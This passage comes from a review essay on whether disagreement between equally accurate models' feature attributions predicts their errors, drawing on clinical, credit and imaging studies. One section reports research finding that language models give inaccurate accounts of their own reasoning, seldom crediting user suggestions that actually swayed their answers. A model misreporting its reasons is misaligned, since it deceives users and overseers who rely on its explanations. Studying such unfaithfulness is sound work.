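In a replication with LIME on five datasets, the gap between tree-tree and tree-linear agreement shrank from 0.261 to 0.078, which is consistent with this concern. Thackshanaramana suggests that LIME makes different models look more alike because it fits a linear model to every prediction. That may be right, but LIME also treats trees and linear models the same way, so the smaller gap may be closer to the truth. Repeating the study with ordinary SHAP on probabilities, using the same background cases for all five models, would help distinguish these explanations.

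The study's main example, a defendant in the COMPAS data whom all five models rate as high-risk, doesn't support its claim either. Thackshanaramana lists five features for each of two models and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.30. The two lists include six different features in total, so each list omits one, which the table ranks last for that model.

| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Squared rank difference |
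|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 (1st) | 0.29 (2nd) | 1 |
| Age | 0.24 (2nd) | 0.42 (1st) | 1 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 (3rd) | 0.08 (4th) | 1 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 (4th) | Not listed (6th) | 4 |
| Sex | 0.09 (5th) | 0.16 (3rd) | 4 |
| Race | Not listed (6th) | 0.05 (5th) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is $1-72/210$, or about 0.66, which counts as agreement under the study's threshold of 0.5. The dataset has a seventh feature that neither list includes. If it ranks below the listed features in both models, the correlation must be between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on its exact place. The correlation could be 0.30 only with something the example doesn't show, such as negative scores or categories split into many extra columns. The two models do have different leading features, which may be what matters most to the defendant.

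### Why trees and linear models might keep differing

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem to show that the gap between trees and linear models is permanent. It assumes that the true risk contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In a linear model, the SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\bar x_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $\bar x_j$ is its background average. The score ignores the patient's other features. A tree can learn the interaction, so its score for a feature can depend on the others. According to the theorem, trees will therefore agree with one another more than with linear models, however much data there is, and the gap is zero only if there is no interaction or both classes can represent the same functions.

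But an interaction doesn't guarantee a gap. Suppose the true risk is $0.1+0.5x_1+0.1x_2+0.02x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent yes/no features that each apply to half of all patients. A tree can learn this exactly, and the best linear model is $0.095+0.51x_1+0.11x_2$. For all four kinds of patient, the two models give the same label at a threshold of 0.5 and, because the interaction is so weak, rank the features in the same order.

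Two models' explanations can also differ without an interaction between features. If risk is high at both very low and very high body temperatures, a tree can learn the U-shaped curve, but a linear model can't and may give temperature no weight. The two models will then rank temperature differently for a patient with a high fever.

The theorem still supports the simpler point that if one class of models can't represent a pattern that another class learns, more data won't make their explanations match. As evidence that interactions matter, Thackshanaramana notes that 12.3 percent of pairs fell below the threshold on banknote data with four features, compared with 61.4 percent on text data with 856. But the number of features could explain that difference just as well.

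### What the reliability score predicts

Thackshanaramana proposes using agreement between models to decide which explanations to trust. The reliability score for a case is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of $k$ models that give it the same label:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x),\phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr)$$

A score above 0.7 means that the explanation can be reported with confidence, and a score below 0.5 means that no single model's explanation should be treated as definitive. To validate the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth model agreed. The fifth model agreed in 89.2 percent of cases with a score above 0.7 and 34.1 percent of cases with a score below 0.5.

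These figures measure agreement with another model, not correctness, because neither the formula nor the validation uses the patient's outcome. If all five models took the same shortcut, such as relying on whether a laboratory value was "unknown", their explanations could match almost perfectly, giving a score close to 1. The validation also used the datasets from which Thackshanaramana derived the thresholds, so the score may perform worse on other data.

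Thackshanaramana takes the contrast between 89.2 and 34.1 percent as evidence against the view that different models capture complementary parts of the same signal, arguing that if they did, disagreement would be spread evenly across cases. But there is no reason to expect an even spread. A creatinine model and a urine-output model might rank features similarly for a patient whose results are all normal and very differently for one with a single abnormal result.

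### Networks that differ only in how training went

Experiments that control the randomness in training give better evidence that equally accurate models of the same class can differ. Apicella and colleagues separately varied three sources of randomness: the network's starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each source and another 100 with all three varying together, and repeated this for four batch sizes on three tabular and two image datasets.

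Average accuracy barely depended on the source. On recordings of spoken letters, it was about 86 percent in every condition. Accuracy varied more between networks with different starting weights (a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points) than with dropout (0.8 to 1.1 points).

The researchers measured differences in predictions by counting the test cases on which at least two of the equally good networks gave different labels. A case counted even if only one network out of 100 differed from the rest. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the most such cases, even though it often left fewer networks within the accuracy tolerance. Varying everything together gave results close to those for starting weights alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the networks differed on up to about 50 percent of test cases.

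Apicella and colleagues compared the top 5 to 25 percent of features by attribution for pairs of networks that chose the same label. They used four attribution methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On tabular data, overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights changed and higher when the data order or dropout changed. The source of variation made less difference for images, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the study can't show whether the data or the architecture was responsible.

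The plain gradient involves no sampling and no background data, so the differences in gradients must come from the networks. On tabular data, the source of randomness that changed attributions most also changed predictions most. This fits the argument that models with different attributions will make different predictions on some cases. But this result compares training conditions, and it doesn't show that two networks' predictions differ more often on the cases where their attributions differ.

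Müller and colleagues address the objection that models can assign the same label with very different probabilities. They trained up to 100 networks per dataset, differing only in their starting weights, and compared the full set of class probabilities. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between networks was between 0.002 and 0.032, but the networks' attributions varied widely in most comparisons. Networks can therefore behave almost identically on real cases and have different explanations. For SHAP, the researchers used a baseline of zero for every feature, so part of the difference may come from how the networks respond to mixtures of real values and zeros that are unlike any real case.

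Before comparing networks, Müller and colleagues checked how many samples each explanation method needed to give stable results. The number varied between networks by a factor of up to 12. On breast cancer data, repeated SHAP runs with 25 samples, the default in the software they used, differed by an average distance of more than 80,000. With 125 samples, the distance was 0.2. An analyst who kept the default could have mistaken this instability for a large difference between models.

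### Whether more data removes the divergence

If divergence came only from having too little data, it would disappear as datasets grew. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tested this on five datasets in *Can we Agree?*. For each dataset, they selected the best three of 17 model types and trained them on increasingly large samples, starting with 16 cases. They then averaged the three models' SHAP explanations at the largest sample size and measured how close each model's explanations came to this consensus as its sample grew.

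| Dataset | Cases | Correlation between sample size and similarity to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham heart study | 4,240 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.86 |
| COMPAS | 18,876 | 0.77 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.33 (not statistically significant) |
| Students | 100 | −0.10 |

Explanations varied a lot below 128 cases and generally became more alike with more data, except on the student data, where they were alike from the start. On the German credit data, the selected models predicted little better than chance, yet their explanations were closer to the consensus with very small samples than with medium-sized ones, so explanations can evidently agree before the models have learned anything useful.

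The design exaggerates the convergence because the consensus includes each model's own explanation at the largest sample size. A model would tend to move toward that consensus even if the three final explanations remained far apart. The results are still consistent with Hinns's results for forests and with Hwang and colleagues' finding that retraining matters less on large datasets.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect more data to help. Let $A$ and $B$ be two models' risk estimates. The squared error of their average is

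$$L\!\left(\tfrac{A+B}{2}\right)=\tfrac12\,\bigl(L(A)+L(B)\bigr)-\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A-B)^2\bigr]$$

The last term is a quarter of the average squared difference between the two models' estimates. So if the models differ on real patients, averaging their estimates gives a lower error than the average of their separate errors. But the averaged model can't beat the lowest achievable error, so if both models' errors are within $\epsilon$ of it, their average squared difference can't exceed $4\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.0025$, their estimates typically differ by at most 10 percentage points.

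Most real models aren't known to be that close to the limit. Two models that are equally accurate but well short of it can still give very different estimates for ordinary patients, for example if one uses only creatinine and the other only urine output. More data won't make their estimates agree if neither model can use the feature it lacks. A linear model that can't learn a U-shaped effect will also keep differing from a tree that can, but with enough data, an ordinary test should show the linear model's higher error.

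As two models both approach the lowest achievable error, they predict nearly the same risk for almost every patient like those in the data. Any large differences remaining in their SHAP scores must then come mostly from how the models score mixtures of feature values that are rare or absent among those patients. More data of the same kind can't remove these differences. The models' predictions start to differ if a hospital begins to see patients who resemble the mixtures, or if two records that used to match no longer do.

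## Does disagreement predict errors in clinical data?

Models that give the same answer can rely on different evidence, but this helps doctors only if the difference helps identify wrong predictions. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, the June 2026 study behind the kidney dataset example in earlier sections, is the most direct clinical test. Akshat Dasula, Prasanna Desikan and Jaideep Srivastava compared XGBoost with Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model that reads each patient's features as text. They measured how far the two models' lists of important features differed, then tried to predict which of the language model's answers were wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B is small and dates from 2024, so its results don't represent late-2026 language models.

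The researchers drew 10,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database, half of them with acute kidney injury. They trained XGBoost on 8,000 and tested the language model on 300 of the rest. To keep the prompts short, they used only the 50 most influential features, which left XGBoost's performance unchanged. For each patient, the language model had to give a yes/no prediction, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its five most important features, stating whether each raised or lowered the risk. The researchers used SHAP to identify XGBoost's five.

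The prompt had four versions. The first contained only the patient's features. The second added XGBoost's top five SHAP features for that patient, with their scores and directions. The third instead added four example patients with known outcomes, and the fourth added both.

| | Features only | With SHAP list | With examples | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 52.0% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
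| Patients labeled as having kidney injury | 0 | 13 | 82 | 113 |
| Disagreement score | 1.536 | 0.881 | 1.395 | 0.378 |
| Jaccard index, top 5 | 0.145 | 0.658 | 0.204 | 0.741 |
| Same top feature as XGBoost | 2.3% | 37.7% | 1.0% | 82.0% |
| Same direction on shared features | 60.0% | 99.9% | 44.1% | 100% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.937 | 0.939 |

XGBoost was right for 82.3 percent of the same patients. The paper doesn't give the counts in the second row, but they follow from the accuracy measures it reports. Although 153 of the 300 patients had kidney injury, the language model almost never predicted it when it was given no examples.

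### How the disagreement score works

The Attribution Disagreement Score is 1 minus Kendall's correlation between the two top-five lists, so it runs from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones. A feature that appears in only one list takes sixth place in the other. Several features can share sixth place, and the usual version of Kendall's correlation corrects for such ties:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_A)(n_0-n_B)}}$$

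$C$ is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both lists, $D$ is the number in opposite orders, $n_0$ is the total number of pairs, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of tied pairs in each list.

If the lists share no features, there are ten features and 45 pairs. The two lists give opposite orders for the 25 pairs that contain one feature from each list. Each list also has ten tied pairs, because the five features missing from it all share sixth place. The correlation is therefore $-25/35$, or about −0.71, and the score is 1.71.

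| Two lists of five features | Jaccard index | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Same features, same order | 1 | 0 |
| Same features, reverse order | 1 | 2 |
| One shared feature, third in both lists | 0.11 | 1.53 |
| No shared features | 0 | 1.71 |

By this measure, two models that list the same five features in reverse order disagree more than two models that share no features. Most doctors would probably say the second pair disagrees more. The paper doesn't specify how it handles ties, but without a correction for them the problem would be slightly worse, because lists with no shared features would score 1.56.

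### Agreement without accuracy

Giving the language model XGBoost's SHAP list cut the disagreement score from 1.536 to 0.881, but accuracy rose only from 49 to 52 percent. The model named XGBoost's features and almost always agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the predicted risk, yet it still labeled 287 of the 300 patients as free of kidney injury. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption", and it evidently means a model can copy another model's reasons without using them.

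Examples, by contrast, raised accuracy by 19 percentage points but barely changed the disagreement score, and the language model named the same top feature as XGBoost for only 1 percent of patients. Across the four prompts, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. The score could still separate right from wrong answers among patients who all got the same prompt, but a low score is weak evidence that an answer is right if one model has seen the other's explanation.

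With both additions, the score fell by 1.158, more than the sum of the separate reductions, 0.796. Dasula and colleagues conclude that examples and SHAP evidence fix two independent gaps in the language model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the SHAP list reveals XGBoost's prediction. If all five features raise a patient's risk, XGBoost has probably predicted kidney injury, and a language model that has learned from examples when to answer yes can repeat that prediction. The researchers acknowledge that the list may leak the label. They reply that the language model didn't always name the same top feature as XGBoost and remained less accurate, but this rules out complete copying, not partial copying.

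### Predicting which answers are wrong

The researchers next built calibrators, models that estimate the probability that the language model is right about a given patient. They used the prompt with examples but no SHAP list. The calibrators' inputs were the disagreement score, the Jaccard index, whether the top features matched, how often the directions matched, each model's confidence, and the difference between the two.

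| Estimate of whether the language model is right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own stated confidence | 0.533 | 0.254 |
| Logistic regression calibrator | 0.551 | 0.043 |
| XGBoost calibrator | 0.710 | 0.080 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The paper highlights its fall from 0.254 to 0.080, but this is not evidence about divergence. The language model stated about 94 percent confidence for nearly every patient and was right 68 percent of the time. Replacing its stated confidence with 68 percent for every patient would remove almost the entire gap, but it would not help a doctor tell any two patients apart.

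The AUROC of 0.710 is better evidence. With 95 wrong answers and 205 right ones, its margin of error is about 0.07 either way, so the XGBoost calibrator predicts errors better than chance. But this may not be due to divergence, because the calibrator also uses XGBoost's confidence as an input, and the language model's accuracy varied with that confidence.

| XGBoost's confidence | Patients | XGBoost's accuracy | Language model's accuracy |
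|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 35 | 74.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 160 | 73.1% | 73.8% |
| 0.85–1.00 | 105 | 99.0% | 64.8% |

Dasula and colleagues call this an "inverse difficulty effect" because the language model did worse on the patients who were easiest for XGBoost than on the middle group. However, it did worst on the patients who were hardest for XGBoost, and with groups this small, chance could explain the nine-point drop between the middle and top groups. If the rise and fall are real, a tree-based calibrator could learn them but a logistic regression couldn't, which might partly explain the gap between 0.551 and 0.710. These three groups alone would give an AUROC of only 0.58, so the calibrator must also have used finer differences in confidence or some of the divergence measures. Retraining the calibrator without the divergence measures would show how much they contribute, but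 the paper doesn't report this ablation.

A much simpler signal works at least as well as the calibrator. The paper reports how often each model was right, which gives these counts:

| | Language model right | Language model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as XGBoost | 196 | 44 |
| Opposite label | 9 | 51 |

Suppose a doctor trusts the language model only when its label matches XGBoost's. This rule is correct for 247 of the 300 patients, or 82 percent, compared with 77 percent for the calibrator. The rule's AUROC is 0.75, and it requires no explanations. The calibrator didn't receive the labels, but it may have gotten some of the same information from the directions. If one model lists reasons to expect kidney injury and the other lists reasons not to, they have probably given opposite labels.

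Both models gave the same label to 240 patients, and 44 of those labels were wrong. Comparing labels can't find these errors, so this is where comparing explanations would have to help. If the disagreement score were higher for these 44 patients than for the other 196, it would reveal errors that a vote between the models misses. The researchers have the data to check this, but they report the score only as an average for each prompt. A sample of this size could detect a strong signal but not a weak one, because the AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.1.

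### Stated reasons and actual reasons

The language model generated its own list of features, while SHAP computed the list for XGBoost. A high disagreement score could therefore mean that the models rely on different features, or that the language model's list does not match the features it relies on. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared the two kinds of explanation for four language models, using financial data on bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licenses. They computed SHAP scores from each model's probability estimates, which took about 440 queries per case. They also gave the model each feature's name and asked whether its impact would be positive, negative or neutral. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched the direction of its SHAP scores for 25 percent of features, or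 29 percent when it also had to give a reason. Random guessing would match a third. The best of the four, Gemma 2 9B, matched on 50 percent of features, or 57 percent when it had to give a reason.

These results are a weaker test of self-knowledge than they seem, because the prompt asked about a feature's impact on "the classification task" rather than on the model's own predictions, and didn't mention a particular company or borrower. A model could answer sensibly about bankruptcy in general and still use the feature differently in its own predictions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), the same group's study of loan defaults, treats language models' explanations as claims to check against SHAP, which is a reasonable default.

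Newer and larger models also misreport their reasons. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models quiz questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and had each model say what information its answer relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four attempts without it.

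Nine of the eleven models credited only 1 to 31 percent of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of them, but also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did best, crediting 55 percent of the influential suggestions and 23 percent of the others. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of suggestion was 0.66, where chance is 0.50. The same score for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.49 to 0.86 after the researchers trained it on statements corrected by the removal test.

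Hospital records are very different from quiz questions, but the removal test would be easy to apply to them. If the language model lists creatinine as its main reason for predicting kidney injury, researchers can change the patient's creatinine from "high" to "normal" and ask again to see whether the prediction changes. Testing all five listed features for 300 patients would take 1,500 more queries per prompt. Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination, but it would reveal many stated reasons that didn't affect the model's prediction.

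Self-reports aren't worthless, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. Each model made a prediction and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The benefit is

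$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the gain is 0.3, because it removes 30 percent of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, so the self-reports contained some information specific to the model. But in roughly 6 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. A self-reported list of features may therefore help predict a model's behavior on average but still mislead in an individual patient's case.

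### Do more accurate models agree more with a reference model?

AlMarri and colleagues also compared the language models' SHAP scores with those of a LightGBM model trained on the same financial data. Both sets of scores are computed, so this comparison doesn't rely on self-reports. In the table, accuracy is the language model's AUROC, and agreement is Kendall's correlation between its ranking of the features and LightGBM's.

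| Language model | Bankruptcy: accuracy, agreement | Loans: accuracy, agreement | Licenses: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.641, 0.011 | 0.669, 0.000 | 0.601, −0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.624, 0.116 | 0.651, 0.124 | 0.573, −0.143 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.630, −0.042 | 0.591, 0.190 | 0.433, 0.029 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.524, 0.084 | 0.616, 0.276 | 0.439, −0.276 |

The more accurate language models tended to agree less with LightGBM, with rank correlations between accuracy and agreement of −0.6, −0.8 and −0.8 on the three datasets. Gemma was the most accurate on all three, but agreed least with LightGBM on two and second least on the other. If diverging from a well-established model were a sign of bad reasoning, the more accurate models should have agreed with it more. Four models are too few to establish that agreement goes with lower accuracy, SHAP scores computed with just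 five background points are rough, and all four models predicted poorly. Still, these results don't support using agreement with a reference model as a measure of quality.

### Errors and explanations in lung scans

In a study of lung cancer, the link found between explanations and errors concerned which regions the explanations highlighted, not how much they diverged. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three different neural networks to detect cancer in CT scans. The networks' predictions had correlations of about 0.99 with one another, but their LIME explanations had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.25. LIME mostly highlighted the lungs in correctly classified scans, but in misclassified scans it mostly highlighted regions outside them, such as the chest wall or the background.

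An analyst could use this pattern with just one network and an outline of the lungs. Comparing the networks' explanations adds little, because they had little in common even though the networks were right about at least 94 percent of scans. If explanations usually diverge when the predictions are correct, divergence alone can't identify the few errors. Poudel and Veksler also don't report how much LIME's explanations vary when it runs twice on the same network, so part of the divergence may be noise.

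The link between errors and LIME highlighting regions outside the lungs is based on very few cases. The smallest test set that fits all three reported accuracies has 144 scans, in which the networks would have made 2, 3 and 9 errors. The researchers don't report how often LIME highlighted regions outside the lungs for correct predictions, so it is unclear how many false alarms a check for such highlighting would produce.

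### What clinical studies do with divergence

Clinical researchers who compare equally good models often treat agreement as a reason to trust the explanations, and most don't use disagreement to find errors. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, a study of adults in Indian informal settlements, compared SHAP rankings from the three best tree-based models. *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (2026) measured top-ten overlap and rank correlation between models. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries*, the rankings from three models were strongly correlated, but poor nutrition was highly important only in the logistic regression, and smoking mattered more in the two tree ensembles. These rankings average over many patients, so they can't show which patients' predictions are wrong.

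Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) used divergence to choose between models in *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*. They wanted to predict which of 101 adults with hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal form of extreme inflammation, would survive for six months. Their best model was a random forest with an AUROC of 0.81. They kept the other random forests and boosted trees that scored above 0.77 and searched for the ones that behaved most differently.

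For each feature, they drew a curve of the model's average prediction as the feature's value changed. Their Profile Disparity Index is the share of the feature's range over which two models' curves move in different directions:

$$\text{PDI}=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbf{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sgn} g_1'(z)\neq \operatorname{sgn} g_2'(z)\bigr]\,dz$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two curves, and $a$ and $b$ are the feature's lowest and highest values. If predicted survival falls with age in both models up to 60 but then rises in one of them, the index for ages 20 to 80 is one third. A flat stretch counts as different from a rising one, so the index can be large for models that differ only slightly.

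The models differed most on platelet count and blood clotting time. Two boosted-tree models predicted 70 to 80 percent survival for patients with normal clotting times and less than 60 percent when clotting took longer than about 40 seconds. Kobylińska and colleagues judged that these models handled clotting time better than the random forest, even though the random forest had a higher AUROC. This is a sensible use of medical knowledge, and it implies that the random forest should make more mistakes about patients whose blood clots slowly. The researchers didn't test this, and with 101 patients they would have had few cases to test it on. They also applied the method to four other medical datasets, but counted it as successful if the models it picked had visibly different curves.

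In *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022) treated disagreement as uncertainty about a feature's importance. They used records of 20,000 intensive-care patients to sample 350 logistic regressions that predicted death with an error within 5 percent of the best model's. For each model, they measured how much every feature reduced the prediction error, again dividing the credit with Shapley values. They then combined the results as if each model were a separate study in a meta-analysis, which gave an average importance for each feature and a range that should contain its importance in 95 percent of similar models.

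Creatinine ranked 13th of 21 features on average, but it ranked in the top seven in 19 of the 350 models. Ning and colleagues suggest studying those 19 models further, but they compared the models only by overall error. Comparing the 19 models' mistakes on patients with high creatinine to those of the other 331 would show whether the difference in ranking matters.

The same approach can help researchers decide which features to leave out. Ning, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction*, studied 7,490 cardiac arrest patients in Singapore, of whom 15.4 percent survived. A standard method of choosing features produced a model with 11 features, including race, but race had no statistically significant importance across the near-optimal models. The researchers excluded race and six other features that also lacked statistically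 significant importance, and built a model with nine features. The AUROC was 0.860 for the model with race and 0.861 for the one without it.

These two models are equally accurate but rely on different features, so they would be a good place to look for errors that the overall figures don't show. In the model with race, Malay patients had 36 percent lower odds of survival than Chinese patients with the same other features. If that difference is real, the model without race may overestimate survival for Malay patients, who made up 16 percent of the group. If the difference is due to chance in the sample, the model with race may underestimate their survival. Comparing predicted with actual survival among the Malay patients in the test data could show which is happening, but the nearly identical AUROCs can't.

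## Does disagreement find errors that confidence misses?

A hospital can decide which predictions to double-check by looking at how close the model's risk estimate is to the decision threshold and whether a second model predicts the same label. Both checks take little compute. SHAP scores take far more, so comparing them between models is worthwhile only if it finds errors that these checks miss.

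A score can be clearly related to errors and still be a poor guide to individual cases. In this invented example, 10 percent of a model's 1,000 predictions are wrong, and a divergence score flags 60 percent of the wrong predictions and 35 percent of the right ones. That makes 60 wrong and 315 right predictions, so only 16 percent of the flagged cases are wrong:

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.35}=\frac{0.06}{0.375}=0.16$$

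The flag carries some information, since only 6.4 percent of the unflagged predictions are wrong, but confidence could account for all of it. Suppose the model's confidence is high for 700 of the patients and low for the other 300, and that attributions diverge more often when it is low.

| | Predictions | Wrong | Flagged | Wrong among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 700 | 28 (4%) | 150 | 6 (4%) |
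| Unsure | 300 | 72 (24%) | 225 | 54 (24%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 375 | 60 (16%) |

Within each row, flagged predictions are wrong exactly as often as the rest, so a doctor who already knows the model's confidence learns nothing from the flag. The doctor would find 72 errors by reviewing the 300 unsure predictions, but only 60 by reviewing the 375 flagged ones. The pattern is realistic because Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally vary more for uncertain predictions.

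### Disagreement is already part of confidence

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, studied this problem for an ensemble that averages its members' predictions. One way to order cases for review is by the entropy of the average prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. Another is by how much the members disagree. The two are closely related:

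$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+D$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability from member $m$, $\bar p$ is the average over the $M$ members, and $H$ is entropy. The first term on the right measures the members' individual uncertainty, and $D$ measures their disagreement. The three patients below each have risk estimates from two models.

| Risk estimates | Average | Entropy | Members' own doubt | Disagreement |
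|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

If the average is accurate, the first patient's label has a 50 percent chance of being wrong and the third patient's about 15 percent. But ranking the patients by disagreement would put the third ahead of the first, because disagreement doesn't measure uncertainty that the models have in common.

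Disagreement could still add something to entropy if it identified a group of unusually difficult cases. In Bernardino and Aparicio's mathematical model, every member's output contains some noise that all members share and some of its own. The members' own noise is larger in a minority of "shifted" cases, which disagreement helps to pick out. But averaging cancels the members' own noise, so the more members there are, the less it matters whether a case is shifted. For two cases with the same average output, one shifted and one ordinary, the difference in the probability of error is at most

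$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the shared noise, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_0$ are the standard deviations of each member's own noise in shifted and ordinary cases. With $s=0.5$, $\tau_1=0.9$ and $\tau_0=0.3$, the limit is 22 percentage points for three members but only 2 points for 30. More members make it easier to tell which cases are shifted, but that knowledge becomes less useful for finding errors.

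Bernardino and Aparicio also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members, assuming reviewers could check 10 percent of the cases. In all 40 settings, ordering cases by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ordering them by entropy. A score derived from the mathematical model, using both the average and the disagreement, beat entropy by at most 3.7 points. The simulated ensembles averaged probabilities, but the proof applies to ensembles that average log-odds, so the simulations support the proof's reasoning without directly testing it.

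This result comes from theory and simulation about predictions, and it doesn't transfer directly to attributions. Entropy includes the disagreement between predictions by definition, but not the divergence between attributions, so that divergence could in principle add information. It can be tested the same way, by comparing it against confidence with the labels and the number of reviews held fixed. More background cases make SHAP scores more repeatable, but measuring divergence more precisely won't find more errors if divergence has little to do with them.

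### When a second model helps

Experiments on language models suggest that a second model's predictions are most useful when the second model isn't a near copy of the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared copies of the same model, with weights rounded to different degrees, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. For the smaller of two models, entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.682, and the best measure of disagreement between copies scored 0.684. Adding disagreement to several measures of confidence improved the AUROC by 0.009, but that gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the disagreement scores among questions from the same task with similar entropy. Asking the same model again with the answer options in a different order worked better, with an AUROC of 0.732.

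Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one language model's answer was according to a second model. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The advantage comes from errors that the first model makes confidently, which its own entropy can't reveal. But for one pair of models on a trivia dataset, the method did worse than the first model's own confidence, scoring 0.69 against about 0.81. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports smaller gains from a similar comparison on math problems, from 0.718 to 0.773 on one dataset and from 0.817 to 0.851 on another.

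These results are good evidence for comparing models. But the second model's output alone can expose confident errors, so a score based on divergence between attributions has to improve on both that output and the first model's confidence.

The best evidence that models' reasons can help predict errors better than their votes alone comes from *DiscoUQ* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents. The share of agents that voted for the winning answer predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of 0.637. Adding measures of how the agents' written responses disagreed raised this to 0.706. The most important measure was how certain the majority sounded. Leaving it out lowered the AUROC by 0.023, so about a third of the gain may come from confidence rather than disagreement. Written responses are very different from SHAP scores, but the result shows that the content of a disagreement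 can matter as well as its size.

### Estimating an error rate is easier than finding errors

Disagreement between models can closely match their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on the same images with different random seeds. The share of new images on which the two networks chose different labels was close to the share that one of them got wrong, so the researchers could estimate test error without labels for the new images. The two rates could have been far apart, since two networks that gave the same wrong labels would never disagree.

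The explanation is calibration. Suppose 80 percent of the networks that a training procedure produces would label a certain kind of patient high-risk, and 80 percent of these patients do fall ill. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability

$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$$

Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one predicts high risk and the other doesn't, which also has probability $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8$. Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average whenever the collection of networks is calibrated in this sense.

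However, a hospital could use the disagreement rate to estimate how many of a network's predictions are wrong and still miss half of the errors by reviewing only the disagreements. Out of 100 such patients, the two networks disagree about 32, and the first network is wrong about 16 of them. Its other 16 errors are among the 68 patients on whom the networks agree. With yes/no labels, two networks always share half of their errors if they have the same error rate and disagree with each other at that same rate.

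The estimate also depends on calibration, which can fail when conditions change. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and the disagreement rate stayed close to the error rate for many combinations but not all.

The same distinction applies to results about attributions. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) cites earlier work on images, which found that models whose explanations were closer to a consensus tended to perform better. A developer could use that finding to choose between models, but it wouldn't help a doctor identify which patients a model has misjudged.

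### Errors that all the models share

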